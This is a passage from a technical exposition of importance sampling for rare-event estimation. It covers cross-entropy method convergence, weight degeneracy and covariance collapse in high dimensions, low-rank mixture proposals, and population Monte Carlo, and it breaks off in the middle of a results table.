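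Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein therefore let the algorithm adjust itself. If the level has not risen by a set amount, the algorithm lowers $\rho$, and if no value of $\rho$ helps, it increases $N$. They prove that this version reaches the threshold after finitely many rounds with probability one, provided that failure has positive probability under every allowed $v$. The fitted parameters also converge to the optimal ones as $N$ grows, under three further conditions:

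- $\log g(x;v)$ is continuous in $v$.
- The set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded.
- A single function with a finite mean bounds $|\log g(x;v)|$ for all allowed $v$.

Homem-de-Mello's later paper, *A Study on the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare-Event Probability Estimation* (2007), develops a version of the method that assumes no particular family of distributions and establishes some of its convergence properties.

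These theorems are weaker than the efficiency results for tilting. They put no limit on $N$, which could be as large as plain Monte Carlo would need, and they do not show that the best member of the family is a good proposal.

### Comparison with variance minimisation

Since the variance determines the error, minimising it directly seems more natural. Using samples from $g(x;v')$, the problem is

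$$\min_v\; E_{v'}\big[\mathbf 1_A(X)\,w(X;v)\,w(X;v')\big], \qquad w(x;v) = \frac{f(x)}{g(x;v)} .$$

This usually has no closed-form solution, and it can have several local minima.

The extra effort of variance minimisation often gains little. In the example with five repairs, the cross-entropy method gives a mean of 4 hours. Variance minimisation gives 3.58 hours, which needs only 3% fewer samples. For $P(N \ge 5)$ with the variance fixed at 1, the cross-entropy mean of 5.19 needs only about two more samples than the variance-minimising mean of 5.10 to reach a 10% error. Chan, Glynn and Kroese (2011), in *A comparison of cross-entropy and variance minimization strategies*, found that both criteria gave the same parameters in the cases they studied, and suggested that the criteria may be asymptotically identical.

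That suggestion does not hold for every family. If the engineer also fits the variance of a normal proposal, the two criteria disagree completely.

### A closer fit with infinite variance

The best normal proposal in the Kullback–Leibler sense has the mean $m$ and variance $\lambda$ of the zero-variance distribution. For $P(N \ge a)$, Beh and colleagues derive both from two integrals, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density:

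$$\int_a^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \varphi(a), \qquad \int_a^\infty x^2\varphi(x)\,dx = a\,\varphi(a) + p .$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the mean and the second moment given failure, so

$$m = \frac{\varphi(a)}{p}, \qquad \lambda = a\,m + 1 - m^2 .$$

At $a = 5$, $m = 5.19$ and $\lambda = 0.033$. The variance is small because most failures lie just above 5. The second moment of the estimator is then the integral from 5 to infinity of

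$$\frac{f(x)^2}{g(x)} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-x^2 + \frac{(x-m)^2}{2\lambda}\right).$$

The coefficient of $x^2$ in the exponent is $\frac{1}{2\lambda} - 1 = 14.3$. It is positive for any $\lambda$ below 1/2, so the variance is infinite, as it was for the earlier normal proposal that was too narrow. Beh and colleagues show that the moment of order $1+\eta$ is finite only for $\eta$ up to $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.034 here, so the mean is finite but moments of order above 1.034 are not.

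| Variance of the proposal (mean 5.19) | Divergence from $g^*$ | One-sample relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 3.8 |
| 0.033 | 0.39 | infinite |

The proposal closest to $g^*$ is the only one in the table with infinite variance, but its estimates still converge to $p$. Beh and colleagues prove that the relative estimate $\hat p/p$ converges to 1 if and only if the ratio $g^*(Y)/g(Y)$, divided by the number of samples $n$, converges to zero in distribution, where $Y$ is a failure drawn from $g^*$. This condition depends on the ratio for typical failures. A few extreme failures can still make the average ratio infinite, and with it the variance. At $a = 5$ the ratio is below 10 for about 99% of failures.

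With 1,000 samples, the narrow proposal's typical error is about 3%, compared with 7.5% for the proposal with variance 1. The narrow proposal rarely produces samples above 5.75, but only 1.6% of the failure probability lies there. Beh and colleagues also prove that the divergence stays bounded as $a$ grows, tending to $\frac12\log(2\pi/e) = 0.42$. The estimator is therefore consistent for any $n$ that tends to infinity, however slowly, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs $n$ to grow faster than $1/p$.

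They conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may still converge faster once it has enough samples to converge at all. For $P(N \ge 5)$, a rough calculation puts the crossover near $10^{15}$ samples, far beyond any practical budget. A more practical problem is that the engineer can no longer trust the error bar, because the variance computed from a finite sample is always finite, and nothing in the output shows that the true variance is infinite.

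*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fitted covariance matrix collapses in the same way whenever failures concentrate along some direction as the threshold rises. The paper prevents this by keeping the covariance matrix of every component in a normal mixture above half the nominal one, which also makes the estimate's variance finite for any failure set. In the example above, a sampling distribution with a variance just over this limit of 1/2 needs about 380 samples for a 10% error, fewer than one with a variance of 1. Lorek and colleagues stress that the estimate's variance can be finite and still far too large for the estimate to be useful.

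### Replacing the failure indicator with a smooth function

The standard algorithm discards 90% or more of its runs in every round. In 2019 Iason Papaioannou, Sebastian Geyer and Daniel Straub published an improved version that uses all of them. It replaces the indicator $\mathbf 1_A(x)$ with $\Phi\big((h(x)-z)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. When $\sigma$ is very large, this replacement is close to 1/2 everywhere, so the target is nearly the nominal distribution. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the replacement approaches the indicator and the target approaches $g^*$.

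Each round refits the proposal using the weights

$$W_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h(X_i)-z}{\sigma_t}\right)\frac{f(X_i)}{g(X_i;v_{t-1})} .$$

The algorithm picks $\sigma_t$ so that the standard deviation of these weights, divided by their mean, is close to a chosen value $\delta$. It stops when the smooth function is close enough to the true indicator on the current samples.

The improved cross-entropy method uses every run, but some runs carry more information than others. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $N$ weights with coefficient of variation $\delta$ carry about as much information as $N/(1+\delta^2)$ equal ones. This is about 59 runs for $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 4$, the values that Gao and Karniadakis (2025) use in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with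 categorical mixture models*, report that the improved method can overfit in network problems, and they reduce this by adding a prior distribution on the parameters.

Papaioannou and colleagues also introduced a family of proposals that draw a direction and a distance from the origin separately. *Cross Entropy Method and Improved Cross Entropy Method*, the documentation for software from their group at the Technical University of Munich, recommends this family for moderately high dimensions and advises against normal proposals and normal mixtures when there are more than 20 inputs.

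### Where the search goes wrong

How well the search works depends on the failure score. If a simulator returns only "pass" or "fail", every passing run has the same score. The first level is then that score, all the runs count as top runs instead of only 10% of them, and the refit returns the nominal distribution. The search makes no progress until a run fails by chance, which takes about $1/p$ runs. A more detailed score can still lead the search toward the wrong runs. In a driving simulator that scores runs by the smallest gap between cars, the top runs might be harmless traffic jams, while the real crashes start from large gaps at high speed.

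A proposal family that is too simple works poorly when there are several failure regions. In the earlier example, a standard normal variable causes failure above 4 or below $-4.04$. The best normal proposal with variance 1 has its mean at 0.34, because the two regions nearly cancel in the average. This proposal is closer to $g^*$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence than the original standard normal is, but it needs more than twice as many samples as plain Monte Carlo. Fitting the variance as well gives a normal distribution with variance 17.9, which covers both regions and needs about 1,800 samples for a 10% error.

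A compromise between regions can still be useful. Kroese and colleagues estimate the probability that a project takes at least 20 days, given ten activities that each last one day on average. Almost every such delay comes from one of four chains of three activities, with each activity in that chain lasting about seven days. Independent exponential distributions cannot slow one randomly chosen chain at a time, so the fit raised the mean of every activity in the four chains to between 2.2 and 4.0 days. It still reaches a 10% error with about 40,000 samples, compared with 58 million for plain Monte Carlo.

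A mixture proposal can represent separate failure regions, but only if the search finds them. The early levels favour the regions that are easiest to reach from typical inputs, and these may not contain most of the failure probability. Once the proposal has moved towards them, it produces few samples elsewhere, and refitting cannot recover a region that has none.

Gao and Karniadakis tested the improved method on a two-input problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to miss. At the highest threshold, the average of 50 estimates was wrong by 24% with three mixture components and by 31% with six. The estimates with three components varied by only 7%, so repeating the run would not have revealed the error. They reduced the error to 8% by drawing distances from a heavy-tailed distribution in the early rounds and removing surplus components automatically. The heavy-tailed part helps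 the search, but it does not protect the final estimate because it fades out by the last round.

*Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited* (2019) reports that a single normal proposal outperformed normal mixtures in its tests.

Even with a good score and a suitable family, the top runs may be too few for the number of parameters. Kroese and colleagues consider 80 components that each break with probability 0.1, where the system fails if at least 48 break. By symmetry, the best proposal gives every component the same breakdown probability, 0.6. With 10,000 runs per round and $\rho = 0.01$, the multilevel algorithm estimated the 80 probabilities from about 100 top runs. It gave $3 \times 10^{-28}$ with an apparent relative error of 30%, but the true value is $8.1 \times 10^{-28}$. Kroese and colleagues got $7.96 \times 10^{-28}$, with a 1% error, by fitting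 the proposal to failures from a Markov chain that samples $g^*$ directly, which requires an explicit formula for the score. They note that 100,000 runs per round would also improve the multilevel result considerably.

Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein's largest test has a similar weakness. They estimated the probability that ten jobs take at least 1,250 time units to pass through five machines, with 50 random service times. Plain Monte Carlo found no failures in the same computing time, while the average of 100 cross-entropy estimates was $2.7 \times 10^{-8}$. But their confidence interval implies that a single estimate had a relative error of about 170%.

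De Boer and colleagues advise using several times as many runs as there are parameters. Sharing parameters between inputs therefore reduces the number of runs needed. Later work on Markov models written as guarded commands does this by fitting one parameter per command. Fitting a full covariance matrix requires many more runs, because the matrix has 5,050 parameters for 100 inputs. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) analyses this difficulty.

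## Importance sampling in high dimension (from 2003)

With many inputs, a proposal has too many parameters to fit from the available top runs. A second problem arises even when the proposal isn't fitted. When the random inputs are independent, the weight of a run is a product with one factor per input, so small mismatches between the proposal and the nominal distribution in each input compound as the number of inputs grows.

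### How weights degenerate

Suppose the nominal distribution is standard normal in $d$ dimensions, and the proposal is normal with the same mean but variance 1.2 in every direction. With $f_1$ and $g_1$ for the densities of a single input, the second moment of the weights is

$$E_g[w(X)^2] = \left(\int \frac{f_1(x)^2}{g_1(x)}\,dx\right)^{d} = \left(\frac{1.2}{\sqrt{1.4}}\right)^{d} \approx 1.014^{\,d}.$$

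This is 1.15 for ten inputs, about 4 for 100 and 1.3 million for 1,000. By the usual effective sample size formula, 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 2,400 equally weighted ones at $d = 100$. At $d = 1{,}000$, about ten of the 10,000 samples carry most of the total weight, a problem called *weight degeneracy*, and a new batch gives a different answer.

This happens because, in high dimension, nominal and proposal points lie at mostly different distances from the origin. With $d$ inputs, the squared distance of a standard normal point from the origin is close to $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For 1,000 inputs, nearly all nominal points have squared distances within 100 of 1,000, while points from the proposal cluster around 1,200. One proposal sample in 25,000 lands as close to the origin as a typical nominal point, compared with one in nine for 100 inputs.

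Irrelevant inputs do no harm if the proposal draws them from their nominal distribution, because each then multiplies the importance weight by exactly 1. In the earlier five-standard-deviation example, a proposal centred at 5 needed 570 samples for a 10% error, and adding 999 irrelevant inputs drawn this way does not change that number. If the proposal draws them with variance 1.2 instead, the same estimate takes about 860 million samples, more than twice as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

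Structural engineers met this problem when they simulated buildings under random shaking, where every time step adds inputs. In *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (*Structural Safety*, 2003), Au and Beck (2002) worked out when importance sampling still applies to standard normal inputs. Proposals centred at design points remain usable if the covariance matrix at each point is close to the identity. Proposals centred at random pre-samples, which are failing inputs collected beforehand, generally do not work.

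The two differ in their components along directions that do not affect failure. The design point has none, because it is the failing point nearest the origin. A randomly drawn failing input has a component of about ±1 along each such direction, so a proposal centred on that input is needlessly shifted along all of them. With 100 irrelevant inputs, these shifts multiply the weight of a typical failure by about $e^{50}$. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) gave a similar warning about reliability methods in general, although it found that some Monte Carlo procedures cope with many inputs.

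### How many samples are enough

The Kullback–Leibler divergence to the variance-1.2 proposal is $0.0078\,d$, or 7.8 for 1,000 inputs. Its exponential is about 2,500, while the second moment is 1.3 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that the smaller number is the better guide to the required sample size. Their interest began with Donald Knuth's use of importance sampling to estimate that about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ non-crossing paths join opposite corners of a ten-by-ten grid. Knuth saw huge fluctuations along the way, but exact computation later showed that his estimate was surprisingly accurate.

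For a rare failure, let $Y$ be a failing input drawn from the zero-variance distribution $g^*$, let $R = g^*(Y)/g(Y)$, and let $D = E[\log R]$, which is the divergence $D(g^*\|g)$. With $n = e^{D+t}$ samples, where $t \ge 0$,

$$E\left|\frac{\hat p}{p}-1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\big(\log R > D + t/2\big)} .$$

With only $n = e^{D-t}$ samples, the estimate is likely to be too low:

$$P\!\left(\frac{\hat p}{p} \ge 1-\delta\right) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P\big(\log R \le D - t/2\big)}{1-\delta} .$$

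If $\log R$ stays close to its mean $D$, the required sample size is therefore roughly $e^D$. Variance cannot give the second bound, because an estimator with very large variance may still be close to $p$ almost every time. The first bound is loose, however. Reducing $e^{-t/4}$ to 10% takes $10{,}000\,e^D$ samples, and Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants. Li and colleagues point out that such a bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, whereas the chi-squared bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ but may be infinite.

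Chatterjee and Diaconis give incorrect numbers for one example in the paper, which estimates the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 fair coin tosses by sampling from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. They put the probability near $10^{-45}$ and the required sample size at about $10^{28}$. The probability is actually $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$ and $e^D$ is about 5, which is consistent with the efficiency results for tilting.

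Other measures of accuracy give different sample-size requirements. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) measures accuracy over all bounded functions and finds that the chi-squared divergence determines the required sample size, including when the dimension grows. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives separate requirements for several divergences and classes of functions.

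The law of Chatterjee and Diaconis does not settle whether a sample size near $e^D$ is enough, and the width of this unsettled range depends on how much $\log R$ varies. In the variance-1.2 example with 1,000 inputs, treating every input as a "failure", $\log R$ has a standard deviation of 3.7, so the required sample size is uncertain by a factor of about 40 in either direction. Beh and colleagues settled the cases in this range with the condition given in the previous section, that $\hat p/p$ converges to 1 exactly when $R/n$ converges to zero in distribution.

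Their proof treats large and small contributions separately. Samples with a ratio above $\varepsilon n$ supply a share $P(R > \varepsilon n)$ of the estimator's mean, and each adds more than $\varepsilon$ to $\hat p/p$. If this share vanishes, only small contributions remain, and their total variance is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the estimate depends on whether a few large contributions happen to turn up. With 2,500 samples in the example, about half the nominal probability lies where the ratio exceeds $n$, but only one batch in ten contains such a sample. In the other batches, the average weight is typically around 0.5 when it should be 1.

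The condition also shows that sampling failures frequently does not guarantee convergence. Beh and colleagues prove that the estimate may not converge to $p$ even when the expected number of failing samples grows without limit.

### Why a full covariance matrix fails

A normal proposal with a free mean and covariance matrix has $d(d+3)/2$ parameters, which is 65 for ten inputs and 495 for 30. Suppose the cross-entropy method estimates them from $n$ equally weighted top runs. Along directions that do not affect failure, the correct mean is 0 and the correct covariance matrix is the identity, so any departure from these values is noise. To first order, each estimated parameter adds $1/n$ to the logarithm of the second moment. With 100 top runs and ten inputs, this noise roughly doubles the second moment. If the method fitted only a mean and a variance for each input, the same increase would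 occur at about 32 inputs.

With more inputs, this approximation breaks down. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions, and in a noisy estimate they spread out even if all the true variances are 1. By a classical result of Marchenko and Pastur, the smallest is near $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ for $d$ inputs and $n$ top runs. With 100 top runs, this is about 0.5 for 10 inputs and 0.2 for 30. Once a variance falls below 1/2, the estimator's variance can again be infinite. The weights in the next round are then very uneven, which makes the next covariance matrix worse, and after a few rounds the matrix can collapse.

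El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, demonstrated this on a very simple problem. The system fails when the sum of $d$ standard normal inputs exceeds $3\sqrt d$, so $p = 0.00135$ for every $d$. The standard cross-entropy method had a significant error once there were about 15 inputs, and the improved version once there were about 25. The estimates stayed accurate when they fitted only the mean and the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so the error comes from the off-diagonal entries. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, by Beh, Morio and Simatos, puts the upper limit of the standard method's useful range at about ten inputs.

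### Proposals with fewer parameters

A standard normal point in high dimension almost always lies at a distance close to $\sqrt d$ from the origin, so its direction largely determines whether it fails. The von Mises–Fisher distribution is a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere, with density at a unit vector $a$ proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot a}$, where $\mu$ is the mean direction and $\kappa$ sets the concentration. The distribution has $d$ parameters, and a mixture of them can cover several failure regions. Since $|x| \approx \sqrt d$, the factor $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot x/|x|}$ is close to $e^{(\kappa/\sqrt d)\,\mu\cdot x}$, so each component is nearly an exponential tilt.

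In *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) report that von Mises–Fisher mixtures need many samples and perform worse in low dimensions. The family mentioned in the previous section, which also samples the distance from the origin, fixes the second problem by drawing that distance from a Nakagami distribution. Uribe and colleagues put the practical limit of such families on the order of 100 inputs.

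*Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) pairs this family with a neural network that predicts the failure score, to save simulator runs. The method runs the simulator only on selected samples that lie near the predicted failure boundary and differ from one another. In tests with up to 100 inputs, it was about as accurate as running the simulator on every sample.

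A different remedy keeps the normal family but adjusts the variance in only a few directions. El Masri and colleagues use a single direction, that of the estimated mean $\hat m$ of the failing inputs:

$$\Sigma = I + \big(\hat v^\top \hat\Sigma\,\hat v - 1\big)\,\hat v\hat v^\top, \qquad \hat v = \frac{\hat m}{|\hat m|} .$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the usual noisy covariance estimate, and the method takes only one number from it. The choice of direction makes sense because inputs that do not affect failure keep a mean of zero among the failing runs, so the true mean lies entirely within the directions that affect failure. The method needs no gradients or extra runs, and it gave accurate estimates with 200 or more inputs, including in cases where the unprojected methods failed above 30 inputs. El Masri and colleagues restrict it to problems with a single failure region, since opposite regions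 would again cancel in the mean.

The eigenvectors of the failing inputs' covariance matrix would be better directions if that matrix were known exactly. *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension* (2021) ranks them by $\ell - 1 - \log \ell$, where $\ell$ is the eigenvalue. Adjusting the variance along an eigenvector lowers the divergence by half this amount, so the reduction is 1.2 for $\ell = 0.033$ but only 0.15 for $\ell = 2$. To test only the choice of directions, the paper draws exact samples from the zero-variance distribution and ignores the computation this requires. A practical algorithm has only a noisy estimate of the matrix, and the eigenvectors with the most extreme eigenvalues may be artefacts of the noise.

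Gradients can supply more reliable directions. Uribe and colleagues treat the zero-variance distribution as a Bayesian posterior, with the failure indicator in the role of the likelihood, and borrow a dimension-reduction method from Bayesian statistics. They replace the indicator with the smooth function $s(x) = \Phi\big((h(x)-z)/\sigma\big)$ from the improved cross-entropy method and compute the matrix

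$$H = E\big[\nabla \log s(X)\;\nabla \log s(X)^\top\big],$$

where the expectation is over the current round's target distribution. If moving along a direction hardly changes the failure score near failure, the corresponding eigenvalue is close to zero. Uribe and colleagues keep the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which span the *failure-informed subspace*, and run the cross-entropy method inside it. All other directions keep their nominal distribution. The divergence caused by dropping directions is at most half the sum of their eigenvalues, so the engineer can choose the number of directions to meet an error target.

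They expect few directions to matter in many physical models, because such models smooth out variations in their inputs. One of their tests uses a structure whose stiffness varies randomly from place to place. But the method needs gradients of the failure score throughout the search. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) needs derivatives only at the start, to find the most probable failure point. It then adapts the proposal by cross-entropy and reuses all the runs from that adaptation in the final estimate. GeoIS, by Wang and colleagues, also takes its directions from derivatives at the most probable failure point.

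### When the direction is slightly wrong

Choosing one direction makes its accuracy very important. Beh and colleagues derive the divergence for a half-space failure set when the proposal points the wrong way. Take $p = P(N \ge 5)$ again, in any number of dimensions, with the proposal's centre at the ideal distance of 5.19. The table gives $e^D$, the approximate sample size at which the estimate starts to become reliable:

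| Variance along the chosen direction | Exact direction | 26° off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unadjusted) | 5 | 74 |
| 0.033 (ideal) | 1.5 | 18,000 |

An error of 26° is realistic, since in 320 dimensions the average of 50 independent failing inputs is typically off by about that much. Using the ideal variance is then far worse than leaving the variance unadjusted, because the proposal is narrow in a direction along which the true failures spread out.

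### The phase transition

Narrow proposals also make it harder to learn the next proposal. Beh, Morio and Simatos study the estimation of the covariance matrix of a normal vector given an event $A$, using $n$ weighted samples from a normal proposal. They assume that $A$ depends on a bounded number of directions and that the proposal's covariance matrix differs from the identity in a bounded number of directions. Let $\lambda < 1$ be its smallest eigenvalue. The error depends on

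$$M = \frac dn \max_{i \le n} \frac{g^*(X_i)}{g(X_i)} .$$

If $d$ grows faster than $\log n$, the relative error of the estimated matrix tends to zero when $M$ tends to zero and to infinity when $M$ tends to infinity. The factor $d$ appears because a sample's squared length is about $d$, so one sample with ratio $r$ adds a false variance of about $rd/n$ along its own direction.

A short calculation shows how $M$ depends on $\lambda$. Along the narrow direction, the weight is proportional to $e^{x^2(1/\lambda - 1)/2}$. Among $n$ samples with variance $\lambda$, the largest $x^2$ is about $2\lambda\log n$, so the largest weight is about $n^{1-\lambda}$. Then $M \approx d\,n^{-\lambda}$, which is small only if

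$$n \gg d^{\,1/\lambda} .$$

More samples than this are enough under the theorem's assumptions. This many are also necessary, up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, when the directions in which the proposal is adjusted do not affect $A$. They are sometimes necessary even when the proposal is adjusted along the right direction, as for a half-space with a proposal centred at the origin. Ignoring constants, the threshold for 100 inputs is about 10,000 samples when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 million when $\lambda = 0.25$.

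The theorem assumes that the probability of $A$ stays away from zero as $d$ grows. Beh, Morio and Simatos call this assumption crucial and describe the case where the probability tends to zero as essentially unknown. The theorem therefore applies better to the early rounds of the cross-entropy method, where the top 5% or 10% of runs define $A$, than to the final rare failure.

Their experiments suggest that the same mechanism operates there. They tried a linear problem with 100 inputs and $p = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, a quadratic problem with 334 inputs and $p = 6.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and a finance problem with 334 inputs and $p = 1.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Each round used 10,000 runs in the linear problem and 5,000 in the others, and the final estimate used 2,000 more. Two of the methods adjusted the variance along a single direction, either the estimated mean or the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.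 They repeated everything 200 times.

Plain cross-entropy did not converge on the two larger problems, the financial and quadratic ones, and on the linear problem most repetitions diverged after the third round. Projection on the eigenvector did not always converge, and where it did, its relative errors were close to 100%. Projection on the mean did best on all three problems and gave satisfactory estimates for the linear and financial ones, but the quadratic one remained difficult. With the improved cross-entropy method, projection on the mean again did better on the two larger problems, while projection on the eigenvector did slightly better on the linear one.

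In each case the best method was also the one whose proposal had the largest minimum eigenvalue, which was surprising because none of the methods was designed to control eigenvalues. Picking the direction with the smallest estimated variance favours directions whose estimates are low by chance, and the resulting proposal makes the next round's estimate even noisier. A narrow proposal still looks like progress, because the zero-variance distribution is itself very narrow in the direction that matters. The variance floor of one half that Lorek and colleagues impose on normal mixtures, described in the previous section, would limit this growth in noise.

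### Low-rank mixtures and an aircraft test

Projection on a single direction cannot represent several separate ways of failing. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, use a mixture of normal distributions in which each component has the covariance matrix

$$C = \sigma^2 I + W W^\top .$$

The matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and only a few columns, so each component has separately fitted variances along a few directions of its own and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in all the others. Because so many directions share $\sigma^2$, the method can estimate it accurately. With 202 inputs and eight columns, a component has about 1,800 parameters instead of 20,705. The fit uses the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between assigning the weighted samples to components and refitting each component by explicit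 formulas.

They compared this family with full-covariance mixtures, using eight components and 50 trials per problem. The table gives the average cross-entropy results. The last column, calculated from the reported numbers, is the relative error that plain Monte Carlo would have with as many runs as the low-rank method used:

| Problem | Inputs | $p$ | Full-covariance error | Low-rank error | Runs (low-rank) | Plain Monte Carlo |
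|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions | 40 | $9.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | −99.7% | −2.4% | 30,000 | ±19% |
| Four failure regions | 60 | $9.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | −99.9% | 0.1% | 30,000 | ±19% |
| Oscillator | 100 | $9.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | −99.9% | −1.2% | 30,000 | ±19% |
| Oscillator | 200 | $9.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | −99.9% | 0.4% | 30,000 | ±19% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 202 | $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | −99.9% | −49% | 69,000 | ±15% |

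The first four low-rank results are very good, with a spread of 2 to 3 percentage points between trials. The aircraft test is closer to a real safety problem. A simulated F-16 is diving at 950 feet when an automatic system levels its wings and pulls it up. The random inputs are the initial roll and pitch angles and a gradual drift in the sensors that measure them. Failure means hitting the ground or stalling.

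The full-covariance mixture produced only stalls, while the low-rank mixture produced both stalls and crashes. The low-rank mixture is therefore useful to an engineer who wants examples of failures, but its probability estimates averaged about half the reference value, with a spread of 62 percentage points between trials. Plain Monte Carlo with the same 69,000 runs would have produced about 42 failures and a better estimate. Fitting the same family by sequential importance sampling, which moves samples towards failure with Markov chains, took 159,000 runs and gave an average error of −64%.

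None of the five problems has a failure probability below $6 \times 10^{-4}$, so the tests don't show how the method performs on much rarer failures.

### Counting the directions that matter

A simulator can have many inputs but few directions that determine failure. For example, a simulator with 10,000 inputs has a single failure direction if it fails whenever one weighted sum of them is too large. The quadratic test above has 334 inputs but only two failure directions, the overall sum and the difference between the first two inputs. The remedies in this section work when there are few failure directions, so an engineer needs a way to check how many there are.

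When gradients are available, the eigenvalues of $H$ can be used to check whether a few directions are enough. If five eigenvalues are large and the rest add up to 0.01, the five corresponding directions capture the smoothed target almost completely.

Without gradients, the engineer can still test directly whether the candidate directions meet the definition. The engineer takes a failing run, keeps its component in those directions, redraws everything else from the nominal distribution and runs the simulator again. If the candidate directions determine failure, the new run must fail too. In the half-space example, with a candidate direction that is 26° off, only about 9% of the new runs would fail. If 100 reruns of independent failures all fail, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 97% of such reruns would. The test also works for groups of original inputs, including discrete ones,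 if the engineer can sample the redrawn inputs conditional on the fixed ones. The engineer needs to redraw all the supposedly irrelevant inputs together, because redrawing two inputs at once can remove a failure that persists when either is redrawn alone.

The test can only use failures already found, so a direction that matters only in an undiscovered failure region will wrongly appear irrelevant. Some failure sets also can't be reduced to a few directions, even though they are simple to describe. For example, if a system fails when the sum of the squares of its 100 inputs exceeds 200, a single number determines failure, but it depends equally on all 100 directions, so no smaller set of directions would pass the test.

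## Populations of proposals and reuse of past samples (from 2004)

The cross-entropy method uses each round's runs to refit the proposal and then discards them. If one simulator run takes an hour, an engineer would rather use every run in the final estimate. Bayesian statisticians have the same problem when a likelihood is slow to compute. From 2004 they developed separate adaptive methods that keep many proposals at once and, in later versions, reuse all past samples. These methods work for any target density $\pi$ known up to a constant. For a rare failure, the unnormalized target is $\pi = f\,\mathbf 1_A$, and its normalizing constant is $p$.

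### Population Monte Carlo

The algorithm introduced by Cappé, Guillin and colleagues (2004), in *Population Monte Carlo*, carries a population of $N$ points from round to round. In the version below, each point gets its own proposal from one of $D$ kernels $q_d(x,\cdot)$, which are distributions centred on the point with, for example, different step sizes:

```
draw x_1, ..., x_N from a starting distribution and weight them
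α_d ← 1/D for each kernel d
repeat
    resample: pick N points with replacement, in proportion to their weights
    move: from each picked point y_i, choose kernel d with probability α_d
          and draw x_i from q_d(y_i, ·)
    weight: w_i ← π(x_i) / q_d(y_i, x_i)
    α_d ← share of the total weight that belongs to kernel d
```

Every round is a valid importance sampling experiment, so the user can stop after any of them, without the burn-in period that a Markov chain requires.

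The last line should favour the kernels that work best, but Douc, Guillin and colleagues (2007), in *Convergence of adaptive mixtures of importance sampling schemes*, proved that it doesn't. A sample from kernel $d$ has the expected weight $\int q_d\,(\pi/q_d) = \int \pi$, which is the same for every kernel. With enough samples, each kernel's share therefore stays at $1/D$, however bad the kernel is. The remedy is to divide by the whole mixture $\sum_k \alpha_k q_k$ instead of the one kernel that produced the sample. For large $N$ the update becomes

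$$\alpha_d \;\leftarrow\; \alpha_d\; E\!\left[\frac{q_d}{\sum_k \alpha_k q_k}\right],$$

with the expectation under the target. A kernel now gains share if its density is above the mixture's where the target has its mass. Douc and colleagues proved that the shares converge to the ones that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Fitting the whole mixture

The kernels themselves stay fixed in that scheme. Cappé, Douc and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling in General Mixture Classes*, also adapt each component's parameters. Their proposal is an ordinary mixture $g(x) = \sum_d \alpha_d\, q_d(x;\theta_d)$ that no longer depends on the previous points. Let $\bar w_i$ be the weights $\pi(X_i)/g(X_i)$ scaled to sum to 1, and let $\rho_d(x) = \alpha_d q_d(x;\theta_d)/g(x)$ be the probability that a sample at $x$ came from component $d$. For normal components, the new shares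 and means are

$$\alpha_d = \sum_i \bar w_i\,\rho_d(X_i), \qquad \mu_d = \frac{\sum_i \bar w_i\,\rho_d(X_i)\,X_i}{\sum_i \bar w_i\,\rho_d(X_i)},$$

and the covariance matrices follow the same pattern. This is one step of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, and with exact expectations it never increases the divergence from the target to $g$.

With $\pi = f\,\mathbf 1_A$, only failing runs have positive weight, and the update is one step towards the cross-entropy fit of a mixture to those runs. The population method has no sequence of levels and targets the final failure set from the first round. The original 2004 algorithm also keeps the points themselves from round to round, while cross-entropy and the mixture version keep only parameters. Statisticians usually want averages over the target, so they divide by the sum of the weights to cancel the unknown constant. That constant is the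 failure probability $p$, so an engineer instead estimates it with the plain average of the unscaled weights.

Cappé and colleagues tested the fit's reliability on a ten-dimensional target made of two equal normal distributions about 12.6 standard deviations apart. They used three components, 5,000 samples per round and 20 rounds, starting from a wide normal distribution. In the table, "shared credit" means the update above; the alternative credits each sample only to the component that drew it. The defensive versions keep 10% of the starting distribution in the mixture throughout.

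| Outcomes in 100 repetitions | Unusable | No better than the start | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 0 | 45 |
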